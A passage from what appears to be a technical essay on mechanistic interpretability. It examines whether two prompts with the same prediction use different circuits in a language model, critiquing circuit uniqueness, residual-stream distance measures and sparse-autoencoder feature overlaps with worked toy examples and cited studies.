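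On natural prompts, the two shared heads became fully active only at the second repetition. By then the text contains two copies of the loop, just as the ICL prompt does from the start. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that the model begins the loop in some other way and starts copying once there is something to copy. If so, the two conditions use different mechanisms at first and more similar ones later.

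The evidence has several weaknesses. The pairs match only on the most likely token. The model was much less confident at first on ICL prompts, so some of the early differences between heads could reflect confidence. But after a few repetitions the model was highly confident in both conditions, and the heads specific to one condition remained so, which suggests that confidence isn't the whole explanation. Mahaut and Franzon also didn't ablate any heads, so their scores show what each head's output favours but not whether the loop would break without that head.

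They also tested top-p sampling, where the model picks at random from its most likely tokens instead of always taking the top one. When the prompt already contained several repetitions, the ICL loops mostly kept the same words, while the natural loops kept repeating with more varied content. This result is weaker evidence about machinery because sampling acts only on the output probabilities. Sampling would affect two prompts with matching probabilities throughout in the same way, even if the model used different machinery for each.

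The contrast also depended on model size. Pythia-70M relied heavily on the same two heads in both conditions. Pythia-6.9B showed a pattern similar to the 1.4B model's, but Mahaut and Franzon ran it at reduced numerical precision and used 1,000 sentences instead of 16,000. The study is good evidence that one model can produce the same text through partly different heads, but it doesn't show that each set of heads is necessary.

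### The objection that no circuit is unique

All of this assumes that each prompt has a circuit to compare. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, question whether the usual tests can identify one. Applied to two prompts, their argument would go as follows:

1. An explanation of a behaviour says which part of the network produces it and what that part computes.
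2. Researchers accept an explanation if it passes certain tests, for example that the circuit reproduces the network's output by itself, or that its steps respond to interventions as the proposed algorithm predicts.
3. Many incompatible explanations of one behaviour can pass the same tests.
4. No agreed criterion picks one of them.
5. Therefore, if a researcher finds one circuit for the Texas prompt and another for the Dallas prompt, this may only reflect which of many valid circuits the search happened to return.

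The evidence for the third premise comes from networks small enough to search exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the function perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 such mappings between algorithm and network, with at least one for each algorithm.

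The figure of 85 circuits may exaggerate the problem, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Some of the circuits may therefore differ only in parts that hardly matter. It is more troubling that two different algorithms passed the intervention test perfectly, since interventions are supposed to distinguish a real mechanism from one that merely gives the right outputs.

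It isn't clear how far this carries over to language models. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to about 3,700 when it started from algorithms. But when the researchers trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number fell, at least up to four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Language models are much larger than these networks, which suggests more explanations, but they also learn far more tasks, which suggests fewer. Méloux and colleagues accept that transformers may behave differently, but say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale has to show why.

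For the fourth premise, they report that choosing the simplest or sparsest circuit didn't narrow the candidates to one. They also consider the pragmatic view that several explanations are acceptable if each one predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. That may be enough for someone who wants to edit a model, but it doesn't help with the Austin pair, where the question is whether two explanations differ.

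The objection is probably stronger for individual prompts than for tasks. The XOR circuits had to produce the correct output for four inputs, whereas a circuit for the Texas prompt alone could pass by always outputting "Austin". A reasonable test would also require the circuit to output "Sacramento" when the prompt names California.

### Comparing classes of circuits

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because we can compare all the valid circuits for each prompt instead of picking one. Let $C_A(k)$ be the set of circuits with at most $k$ connections that pass the tests on prompt A, and define $C_B(k)$ in the same way for prompt B. We could then say that the prompts need different circuits if

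$$C_A(k) \cap C_B(k) = \varnothing$$

Under this definition, two prompts use different machinery if no circuit of the permitted size works for both. Redundant heads no longer cause a false difference, because a circuit that uses either head works for both prompts. The size limit is necessary because the whole model always works for both, but the choice of limit affects the answer. Two prompts might share no circuit of 50 connections but share one of 100, which could be a combination of a separate circuit for each prompt.

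The tests can include interventions. For example, the Texas and Dallas prompts would count as using the same capital lookup if replacing "Texas" with "California" inside the model changed both answers to "Sacramento", regardless of which redundant head the search returned. On this view, the copying circuits in Bayat Makou and colleagues' study would count as one mechanism despite their different connections, because they could perform each other's function.

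*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) develops a similar idea for comparing models. It treats two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test this without working out either explanation, Sun and Toneva make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism intact. They then check whether a network's internal states are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. The score is 0 if its own variant is always closer, and 1 if it is closer only half the time, since the two networks are then as alike as variants of a single one.

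They tried this on a task with known answers, writing six ways of checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once and generating 100 networks for each. The average score was 0.43 among the four methods that sort the list, but only 0.01 between those four and the two that use counting. On the name-completion task, the average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. Scores like 0.43 also suggest that two mechanisms can be partly the same.

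Sun and Toneva concede that their definition depends on the level of detail and on which translations from neural activity to algorithmic steps the researcher allows. If the researcher allows every translation, an explanation can fit any circuit and the comparison becomes trivial. Only circuits with identical weights count as equivalent if the sole explanation allowed is the circuit itself. Their method also requires finding a circuit first, to identify which components can be changed safely. If the search for that circuit missed one of two redundant heads, some of the "variants" might alter the mechanism.

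One of their experiments comes closer to comparing prompts, because it uses a single model. They compared GPT-2 identifying parts of speech with GPT-2 predicting the next token in ordinary text, and got a score of 0.48. They treated this as a baseline and found higher scores for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which they expected to depend mainly on grammar. But the predictions didn't match, so we can't infer from this experiment what score a pair like the Austin prompts would get.

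So the reply makes claims of difference meaningful again, but only relative to a stated set of tests. Two circuits that respond alike to every intervention tried so far might still respond differently to another one.

### Trott's account of sameness

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) considers what it means for two models to have the same circuit and proposes five ways in which circuits can correspond. They can perform the same function, develop at the same point in training, occupy similar positions, relate to other components in similar ways, or correspond to similar regions of weight space. Trott treats function as the minimum requirement. As Trott explains in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, two circuits meet this requirement if, for instance, removing each one changes its model's behaviour in a similar way.

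Components can correspond in one of these ways but not in another. Trott studied heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, in nine training runs of each of four Pythia models. The heads appeared at about the same time in every run, after around 1,000 training steps, but their positions in the network varied considerably more than their timing. The study measured where the heads attended and didn't test what they contributed to predictions.

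Trott's account is about different models, though a footnote mentions that prompts could be another source of variation. Some of the criteria mean something different when applied to two prompts in one model. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary across models, but within one model it refers to the same head whatever the prompt. Finding the same head in both prompts' circuits is therefore stronger evidence of shared machinery than finding heads in similar positions in two models, although the head may still do different things on the two prompts.

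When a model learns to answer each prompt during training could also be useful evidence. If it learns to answer "The capital of Texas is" long before it can answer the Dallas question, the Dallas answer must depend on something it learned later. That could be the link from Dallas to Texas or a separate shortcut to Austin, so researchers would still need an intervention to find out which.

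## Why distance in the residual stream does not measure different machinery

Researchers can record the residual stream at the last token of the Texas and Dallas prompts and measure the distance between the two vectors, without looking for features or circuits. A large distance doesn't show that the model uses different machinery, because the vectors can be far apart even when the machinery is the same. They can also be identical when the machinery differs.

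### Distances between two states

Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, now at any layer the researcher chooses. The usual measures are:

- Euclidean distance, $\|h_A - h_B\|$, which is the length of the difference between the two vectors.
- Relative distance, $\|h_A - h_B\| / \|h_A\|$, which expresses that length as a share of one prompt's vector.
- Cosine distance, $1 - \dfrac{h_A \cdot h_B}{\|h_A\|\,\|h_B\|}$, which depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

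Euclidean, relative and cosine distance can give different values for the same pair of vectors. If $h_A = (3, 4)$ and $h_B = (6, 8)$, the Euclidean distance is 5. The relative distance is 1 if we divide by the length of $h_A$, or 0.5 if we divide by the length of $h_B$. The cosine distance is 0.

Ignoring length makes some sense in a transformer, because each layer normalises the state before processing it. With root-mean-square normalisation, an MLP block would produce the same output for two vectors that differ only in length. But the model then adds that output to the original state, which would change the direction of the shorter vector more than that of the longer one.

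### Measures that need many inputs

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis compare sets of states. Suppose a researcher writes a Texas-type prompt and a Dallas-type prompt for each of the 50 US states. The matrix $X$ has one row for each Texas-type prompt, and $Y$ has the matching Dallas-type prompt in the same row. After subtracting each column's average, the linear form of CKA is

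$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two sets have the same arrangement, apart from a shift, a rotation and a change of scale. Representational similarity analysis instead lists the distances between all pairs of rows within $X$, does the same for $Y$, and correlates the two lists.

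Neither method works on a single pair. If $X$ and $Y$ have one row each, subtracting the average leaves only zeros, and CKA becomes 0/0. If they have two rows each, CKA is always 1 as long as the rows within each matrix differ, because any two points have the same arrangement as any other two. In representational similarity analysis, two rows give only one distance per list, so the correlation between the lists is undefined.

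The scores are also hard to interpret even with plenty of inputs. If every Dallas-type state were a rotated copy of the matching Texas-type state, CKA would be 1. Ignoring rotation is useful for comparing two models, which have no common axes. But here both sets of states go through the same model, so a head that detects "Texas" along one direction might not detect it in the rotated copies. CKA can therefore be 1 even when the two sets use different features.

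### Far apart with the same machinery, identical with different machinery

Suppose a middle-layer state has three coordinates, with $h_A = (2, 0, 30)$ and $h_B = (2, 0, -30)$. The first coordinate is the score for "Austin" and the second is the score for "Sacramento". Nothing later in the model reads the third, which might record the length of the prompt. The states are 60 apart, and their cosine similarity is

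$$\frac{2\cdot2 + 0\cdot0 - 30\cdot30}{2^2 + 0^2 + 30^2} = \frac{-896}{904} = -0.99$$

so they point in almost opposite directions. But the model gives "Austin" a probability of 88% on both prompts, and every later step does the same work on both. Some earlier component wrote 30 on one prompt and −30 on the other, but the prediction doesn't depend on it, so it isn't part of the machinery.

This toy readout isn't full rank, since it ignores one coordinate. With a full-rank unembedding, two prompts with exactly the same prediction couldn't differ in this way at the last layer. Their middle-layer states could still be this far apart if a later layer removed the difference.

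Zahedi and colleagues found that replacing the copy of "Texas" at the last token with another state rarely changed Gemma's answer. Two prompts could therefore differ a lot in that copy while the model computed both answers in the same way.

The distance can also be zero when the machinery differs, because the residual stream is a sum. Suppose the last token's state is $(0, 0)$ on both prompts. On prompt A, only head 1 writes to it, adding $(3, 0)$. On prompt B, only head 2 does, adding the same vector. The new state is $(3, 0)$ in both cases, so the distance is zero by any of the measures above. But removing head 1 would destroy the answer on prompt A and have no effect on prompt B.

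The two last-token states can even be equal before the heads act, because the heads also read from earlier positions, which hold "Texas" on one prompt and "Dallas" on the other. A researcher who compared the last token's state at every layer would then find no difference. Comparing each head's output separately would reveal the difference, but that means comparing components rather than residual stream states.

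### Any two prompts have different states

Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem, that different prompts almost surely produce different last-token states, makes a non-zero distance uninformative. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Take two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their states as a function of the model's weights.
2. This function is real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, in the way that a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area.
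3. There is at least one setting of the weights for which the two states differ, so the function isn't zero everywhere.
4. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of making the states equal.
5. A step of gradient descent can't squeeze a region with positive volume onto a set with none, so training doesn't create a collision either.

The argument doesn't depend on how the model reaches its prediction, so it applies equally to the Austin pair and to "The capital of Texas is" with and without an extra space. A statistical test of whether the distance is zero would therefore test a hypothesis we already know to be false. The distance can be zero in exceptional cases, such as when two tokens have exactly the same embedding or the model rounds its numbers coarsely, but these exceptions don't make distance more informative.

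Only the size of the distance could be evidence of different machinery, and the theorem guarantees no minimum size. The size also depends on the layer. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest distances between different prompts grew with depth, so a distance at layer 10 isn't directly comparable with one at layer 3.

Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt's exact text from the states at all its positions in one layer. It tries candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the recorded state, then moves on to the next position. This confirms that the states contain the prompt's wording, including details that don't affect the answer, so part of any distance between two prompts' states will reflect differences in wording.

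*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) qualifies the claim that language models are invertible. A transformer is invertible only for a restricted set of inputs, because its linear maps, normalisation and attention can each send different vectors to the same output. The qualified claim is compatible with the first toy example. Two real prompts almost never share a state exactly, but two different vectors inside the model can still lead to the same prediction.

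### A few large coordinates can dominate

Suppose two states have 100 coordinates each. One coordinate is 100 in both states, and the other 99 are each +1 or −1 at random. The large coordinate contributes 10,000 to the dot product, while the products of the other 99 mostly cancel. Both vectors have a squared length of 10,099, so the cosine similarity is about 10,000/10,099, or 0.99. Even if the two states had opposite signs in all 99 small coordinates, it would still be 0.98, so differences in 99% of the coordinates barely change it.

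Euclidean distance avoids this problem because a coordinate that is the same in both states cancels when we subtract. The distance then comes only from the 99 random coordinates and is about 14. But if the large coordinate were 100 in one state and 80 in the other, it would add 400 to the squared distance, about twice as much as the other 99 combined.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found coordinates that dominate cosine similarity in four early transformers (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet). They took 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia text and calculated how much each of the 768 coordinates contributed to the average cosine similarity. In two late layers of XLNet, one coordinate accounted for more than 99% of it. In XLNet's last layer, the dominant coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08.

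These coordinates also affected which pairs looked similar, rather than raising every similarity by the same amount. In layer 11 of BERT, the similarities recomputed after removing one coordinate explained only 4.6% of the variance in the originals, so which tokens counted as similar depended almost entirely on that coordinate. Euclidean distance led to similar conclusions.

To see whether the model relied on these coordinates, Timkey and van Schijndel set each one to zero in turn and measured the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate the predictions in the same way, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer. They were strongly correlated with a token's position and with punctuation. For the Austin pair, whose prompts differ in length, that would be a serious confound. (Averaging the states over all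 tokens before taking the cosine adds a further dependence on length, which can even reverse the sign of a comparison.)

The models in this study are small and old, and newer ones may have different outlier coordinates. But the arithmetic applies to any model with a few very large coordinates, so researchers should check how much each coordinate contributes before interpreting a distance.

### Most of the distance may have little to do with the prediction

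Even without extreme coordinates, prompts could differ mainly along directions that have little direct effect on the next token. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, measured the angle between the unembedding row of the predicted token and the main variance axes, which are the directions along which prompts' states differ most. One of the prompt sets resembles a collection of prediction-matched pairs, with 14 questions that each appear in 16 versions with different phrasing and format but the same answer.

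Averaged over layers and ten instruction-tuned models, the angle was 83.8° for this set, 86.7° for openings of short narratives, and 85.8° for a mixture that included code and several languages. By the last layer, the angles had fallen to about 73°, 82° and 81°, respectively. At 83.8°, moving the state 10 units along a variance axis moves it only about 1.1 units along the predicted token's direction. Two prompts could therefore be far apart along the main axes and still have similar scores for the predicted token.

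The angles are only weak evidence that the model keeps the prediction separate from the main variation, because Guda reports them without a random-direction baseline. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically lies within about a degree of a right angle to any given axis. A difference that is nearly at right angles to the predicted token's direction can still change the scores of other tokens, and later layers can convert it into something that affects the prediction. In Guda's experiments, disrupting the high-variance directions that remained after removing the predicted token's direction changed the model's output immediately. The paper is a preprint by a single author, and its interpretation goes well beyond what the angles show.

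Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, also a single-author preprint, tested this more directly. Bell found the 128 directions at a middle layer along which small changes affected the model's loss most. For many short texts, Bell then measured the distance between the state after the actual next token and the nearest state after a different one. In TinyLlama-1.1B, keeping only those 128 directions preserved 23.77% of this distance on average, the same as keeping 128 random directions. So ordinary distance in this model gave no extra weight to the directions where small changes affected the loss most.

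### Similar states can give very different predictions

A small distance doesn't establish a similarity any more than a large one establishes a difference. For example, the states $(100, 3)$ and $(100, -3)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.998. If the second coordinate is the logit difference between "Austin" and "Sacramento", the first state gives "Austin" a probability of 95% and the second gives it 5%.

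Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, looked for a pattern like this in real models. They put ambiguous words in sentences that call for different meanings, such as "mouse" for an animal and for a computer device, and recorded the state at the ambiguous word in each layer. They measured the cosine distance between the two states. They also applied the unembedding to each state, as if it were the last layer's, and measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions. In GPT-2 Small, the averages for words with unrelated meanings were:

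| Layers | Cosine distance | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0.069 | 2.08 |
| 4–8 | 0.215 | 10.70 |
| 9–11 | 0.167 | 16.45 |

The states moved closer together in the late layers while the predictions moved further apart. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B showed the same general pattern, although in Qwen the distance rose again in the last layer.

The convergence was only partial. In GPT-2, the distance in late layers was still more than twice the distance in early layers, and in Llama the median distance was 0.48 in both. The overall spread of the states also changes with depth. Scott and colleagues cite earlier work that links a compression of the states in the middle layers to massive activations, which are a few extremely large values in the residual stream. A cosine distance of 0.2 may therefore mean different things at different depths.

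They also swapped the states between sentences. After swaps in the late layers, about 95% of the ten most likely tokens matched those of the sentence that supplied the state. This shows that the late states contain the information needed for the prediction, but the result is nearly guaranteed, since the last layer's state fully determines the prediction at its position.

The example sentences "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing" differ only after the word "bank". These models process text from left to right, so the state at "bank" would be the same in both sentences, and swapping it between them would do nothing. The reported effects must come from other sentence pairs or from swaps at a different position.

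Scott and colleagues chose sentence pairs whose predictions differed, requiring a KL divergence of at least 0.5 nats for the distance measurements. The study therefore can't show how far apart the states of a prediction-matched pair would be. But it suggests that researchers can't infer the size of a functional difference from cosine distance. If similar states can lead to very different predictions, there is little reason to expect a small distance to guarantee the same machinery.

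### What rewording an instruction does to the distance

A distance needs a baseline, because wording alone moves the state. The measurements by Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, show how difficult it can be to find a suitable one. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B a game in which it should tell an ally the true value of a secret bit (0 or 1) and give a rival the opposite value. The instruction about rivals had 15 different wordings, one of which served as the reference. The model played the same 400 games under each wording, so only the instruction varied. The average relative distances from the reference were:

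| Layer | Games with an ally | Games with a rival |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 12 | 0.184 | 0.187 |
| 16 | 0.235 | 0.331 |
| 32 | 0.240 | 0.361 |

The instruction about rivals doesn't apply to games with an ally, so rewording it doesn't change the required answer in those games. The rewording still moved the last layer's state by almost a quarter of its length. That shift could simply be a trace of the changed text, so it doesn't show that the model handled the ally's question differently.

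Comparing the columns is more useful. Up to layer 12, rewording had about the same effect on both kinds of game. From layer 16 on, the distance was larger in games with a rival for all 14 alternative wordings. So something that depends on whether the speaker is a rival appears in the middle of the network, although we can't tell from the distances what it is.

CKA between the reworded prompts and the reference wording also fell with depth. It was at least 0.983 up to layer 8 and between 0.568 and 0.969 by layer 28. At the early layers, rewording shifted the states in nearly the same direction in every game, and a shift of that kind does not affect CKA.

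Jayabahu also tried to establish a noise floor in two ways. The first was to rerun the reference wording with a different batch size (the number of games processed at once). This changes the order of the additions and so should cause small rounding differences, but the measured difference was exactly zero at every layer. Jayabahu couldn't explain this and doesn't treat zero as a valid floor.

The second method split the games under one wording into two halves and compared them. This doesn't give a valid floor for paired distances either, because each distance in the table compares the same game under two wordings, while the two halves contain different games, with different secret bits and requests. CKA has the same problem because it needs matching rows. Without a valid floor, we can't tell whether the study's smallest distance, 0.027 at layer 4, reflects anything more than noise.

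Larger distances also didn't reliably come with larger changes in behaviour. Across the 14 wordings, the extra distance in games with a rival had a correlation of 0.73 with the size of the behavioural effect, but this fell to 0.19 (95% confidence interval −0.41 to 0.67) when one extreme wording was removed.

### Standardising and projecting

Researchers can correct the outlier problem by subtracting each coordinate's average over a large sample of text and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every coordinate varies by a similar amount. In Timkey and van Schijndel's study, cosine similarity agreed better with human judgements of word similarity after this correction.

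However, human judgements of word similarity are a poor guide to which steps produce "Austin". Standardising also gives every coordinate the same weight, whether or not the model uses it. In the toy example with 30 and −30, suppose the third coordinate has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 30. The standardised values are 1 and −1, so the states still differ by two standard deviations along a coordinate the model doesn't use. Standardising also can't help when two heads produce the same sum, because the distance is still zero.

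Another option is to compare only the directions that matter for the output. At the last layer, this could mean comparing the logits, but we already know that the logits agree for a prediction-matched pair. At a middle layer, the directions of the output tokens leave out much of the computation.

For example, suppose a middle-layer state has two coordinates, the strength of "Austin" and the strength of "Texas", and a later MLP block adds the second to the first. On the Texas prompt the state is $(0, 3)$, and the MLP block produces the answer. On the Dallas prompt the state is $(3, 0)$ because a memorised shortcut has already produced the answer. Both prompts end with an "Austin" strength of 3.

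Removing the MLP block would destroy the answer only on the Texas prompt, so the machinery does differ here. Projected onto the "Austin" direction, the states differ by 3 before the MLP block and by 0 after it. The projection omits the "Texas" coordinate, which the MLP block works on. It also can't distinguish this case from one where the same lookup happened a layer earlier on the Dallas prompt.

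### Weighting by sensitivity

A more principled repair gives each direction a weight according to how much a small change along it affects the output. For a small change $\delta$ to the state, Bell gives the approximation

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in each direction. We could then use $\sqrt{\delta^\top F\,\delta}$ as the distance, with $\delta = h_A - h_B$. This solves the problem of the unread coordinate. The output doesn't respond to the third coordinate at all, so the states $(2, 0, 30)$ and $(2, 0, -30)$ would be at distance zero.

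But the same weighting hides the difference between the shortcut and the MLP block. The final "Austin" strength is the sum of the two coordinates, so it is equally sensitive to both. The states differ by $(-3, 3)$, and these changes cancel in the sum, so the weighted distance is zero even though the routes differ.

Sensitivity weighting estimates how much the prediction would change if the model moved from one state to the other. Both states in a matched pair give the same prediction, so the more accurately the weighting captures the effect on the output, the closer the distance should be to zero for every matched pair, whatever machinery the model used. Averaging $F$ over many other prompts would avoid this, but the weights would then reflect what affects the prediction on those prompts, which may differ from what affects it on this pair.

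Bell also tested whether the most sensitive directions contain the information that determines a prediction. The experiment used 25 pairs of unrelated texts, A and B, and the 128 most sensitive of 4,096 directions in the middle layer of Mistral-7B. When Bell replaced A's components along these 128 directions with B's, the prediction hardly changed. The median KL divergence from A's original prediction was 0.03 nats, and the top token stayed the same in 96% of cases. When Bell instead replaced the rest of A's state with B's, the prediction moved most of the way to B's. The KL divergence was 5.91 nats from A's prediction and 0.59 from B's, and the top token matched B's in 52% of cases.

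The result may be weak evidence that a distance restricted to the most sensitive directions would miss most of what determines the prediction, because Bell estimated those directions from only 200 short texts. The directions captured 99% of the variation in the loss gradients for those texts, but only 6.7% for a separate set of 200. A random choice of 128 directions out of 4,096 would capture about 3% on average. So the experiment may mostly have swapped an arbitrary 3% of the state, which we would expect to have little effect.

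A related test used 2,000 texts for the smaller models. Deleting the 128 most sensitive directions changed TinyLlama's predictions by 0.006 nats and GPT-2 Small's by 5.85 nats. Keeping only those directions changed GPT-2 Small's predictions by 2.97 nats, less than deleting them did. Whether the sensitive directions matter most for the prediction therefore seems to depend on the model.

### Stable regions

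Bell points out that the sensitivity formula would have predicted a large effect from deleting the most sensitive directions. The formula applies only to small changes, and the deletion was too large. The same limitation affects comparisons of two prompts, because their states can be far apart.

A stable region is a part of activation space where moving the state barely affects the output. At its edge, a small further move can change the output sharply. Suppose a neuron outputs $\max(0, x - 5)$. Moving $x$ from 1 to 4 has no effect, but moving it from 4.9 to 5.9 raises the output from 0 to 0.9. The local sensitivity at $x = 1$ is zero, so a distance weighted by that sensitivity would be zero between $x = 1$ and $x = 8$, even though the neuron's output would rise from 0 to 3.

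Two states can therefore be far apart within one stable region, or close together on opposite sides of an edge. A matched pair could also occupy two separate regions that both lead to "Austin". A researcher could check this by moving the state gradually from $h_A$ to $h_B$ and seeing whether the model keeps predicting "Austin". If the prediction changes along the way, the states probably lie in different regions. But the model could still use different routes for the two states even if the prediction persists. In the example with the MLP block, the midpoint between $(0, 3)$ and $(3, 0)$ is $(1.5, 1.5)$, which also gives "Austin" a strength of 3.

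### Where distance is useful

Distance still has advantages. A researcher can compute it at every layer for thousands of pairs by running the model once per prompt, while finding a circuit for each prompt takes much more work. It doesn't require a dictionary of features, so it includes whatever a sparse autoencoder would leave in its error term. It also doesn't require a task with a known answer or a corrupted version of each prompt.

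If the distance between two prompts' residual stream states is zero at every position that later layers use, those layers must do exactly the same computation on both prompts. The earlier layers may still have computed differently. Different prompts almost never produce identical states, so in practice a researcher would need to show that the remaining differences have no effect.

A large distance can count as evidence if the researcher knows how often it occurs in other pairs. Suppose a distance above some threshold occurs in 60% of pairs where the machinery is known to differ and in 5% of pairs where the wording differs but the machinery is the same. Finding such a distance would then multiply the odds of different machinery by 12, which would raise a starting probability of 20% to 75%. Those two percentages are hard to obtain because they require pairs whose machinery has already been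 established in some other way.

Distance is probably most useful for choosing which layers to investigate. For the Austin pair, a researcher could measure how far the Dallas prompt's last-token state is from that of "The capital of the state called Texas is", with the Houston prompt and a few rewordings of the Texas prompt as controls. If the Dallas prompt were much farther from the Texas prompt than the controls were, but only in layers 12 to 18, it would make sense to start patching activations there.

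## Comparing the features that two prompts activate

A distance combines every difference between two states into a single number, while a feature comparison lists the differences separately. In the toy example with the states $(2, 0, 30)$ and $(2, 0, -30)$, the distance of 60 did not show that the states differed only in a coordinate the model never reads. Suppose a sparse autoencoder had learned one feature for "Austin", one for long prompts and one for short prompts. The "Austin" feature would have the same strength on both prompts, and only the two length features would differ. A researcher could then test whether those two features affect the answer.

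Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used features in this way to find how collections of text differ. They ran each text through Llama 3.3 70B, recorded which of 65,536 features became active, and compared each feature's frequency across the collections. They tested the method on collections with a known difference, such as film descriptions from different genres. A language model then rated how well the descriptions of the top five features matched that difference, with 1 for the same and 0.5 for related. The ratings averaged 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones of voice. Because Llama only processed text written by others, the study shows that features can identify differences in content, but it does not show whether those differences affect a prediction.

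### The procedure

A comparison of the Austin pair takes five steps:

1. Choose a dictionary, a layer and the token positions to compare.
2. Run the model on both prompts and encode the activations at those positions, which gives each feature $j$ a strength $z_j$ on each prompt.
3. Compare which features are active and how strongly.
4. Estimate how much each feature contributes to the shared prediction.
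5. Inspect the features that differ and test what they respond to.

Both prompts end in "is", and the prediction comes from that token, so it makes sense to compare their features there. It also makes sense to compare the features at "Dallas" with those at "Texas", because Zahedi and colleagues found that in Gemma the hidden state at the city's name controlled the answer until about layer 24. A comparison at "is" in an early layer would therefore miss the step from Dallas to Texas.

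One can also pool each feature's strength across positions, for example by taking its maximum over the prompt, as Jiang and colleagues did. This avoids matching positions between prompts, but it counts a feature as shared even if it is active at "Dallas" on one prompt and at "is" on the other. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tried several kinds of pooling on Gemma-3-27B. Taking the maximum pushed the overlap close to 1, and taking the mean gave erratic results from layer to layer. Only using the last token cleanly separated related texts from unrelated ones.

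The choice of dictionary also affects the result. When Karne switched from a dictionary of about 16,000 features to one of 262,000, all the overlaps fell, though their order stayed the same. An overlap of 0.4 in one dictionary therefore isn't comparable with 0.4 in another.

### Three overlaps for one pair

The simplest measure is the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union. If $F_A$ and $F_B$ are the sets of features active on each prompt, it is

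$$J = \frac{|F_A \cap F_B|}{|F_A \cup F_B|}$$

Suppose two prompts each activate eight features and have four in common. Together they activate twelve different features, so the index is 4/12, or 0.33.

This treats a barely active feature like a very strong one. The weighted version uses the strengths:

$$J_w = \frac{\sum_j \min(z_j^A, z_j^B)}{\sum_j \max(z_j^A, z_j^B)}$$

If the four shared features have a strength of 10 on both prompts and the others have a strength of 1, the numerator is 40 and the denominator is 40 + 8 = 48. The weighted index is 40/48, or about 0.83.

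So a third of the features active on either prompt are active on both, and these make up most of the activation. Neither number shows how the model gets to "Austin", since the four strong features might only represent the words "The capital of". To find out, we need each feature's effect on the prediction. A quick estimate is activation times gradient:

$$e_j = z_j\,(d_j \cdot \nabla m)$$

Here $m$ is the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento", $\nabla m$ is its gradient with respect to the activation, and $d_j$ is the feature's direction. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes this method of choosing tokens to favour and disfavour, backpropagating from the logit difference, and sorting the features by activation times gradient. One backward pass gives the estimate for every feature. A logit difference works better than a probability because a probability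 near 1 barely changes when the activations change slightly.

In the example, suppose $m$ rises by 0.025 per unit of each shared feature and by 0.75 per unit of each of the others. The shared features then contribute 10 × 0.025 = 0.25 each and the others 0.75 each, which adds up to 4 on both prompts. Putting these effects into the weighted formula in place of the strengths gives

$$J_e = \frac{4 \times 0.25}{4 \times 0.25 + 8 \times 0.75} = \frac{1}{7} = 0.14$$

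The same pair now has overlaps of 0.33, 0.83 and 0.14. The third is the closest to the question of machinery, and here it suggests that the model produces "Austin" mostly through different features. (Some effects are negative in practice. We can handle these by treating a feature's positive and negative effects as separate items, so that raising "Austin" on one prompt and lowering it on the other doesn't count as overlap.)

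The maximum Jaccard index also depends on the sizes of the sets. If one prompt activates 8 features and the other activates 20, the index can't exceed 8/20, or 0.4, even if the 20 include all 8.

### Active features and used features

A feature can be strongly active yet have almost no effect on the answer. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from Gemma-2-9B, which completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. They ranked features by how closely each one's activation tracked the answer's probability across prompts. Setting the top feature to zero barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Setting the 23rd to zero raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the activation only a quarter as much. They picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but their wider results are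 consistent with it.

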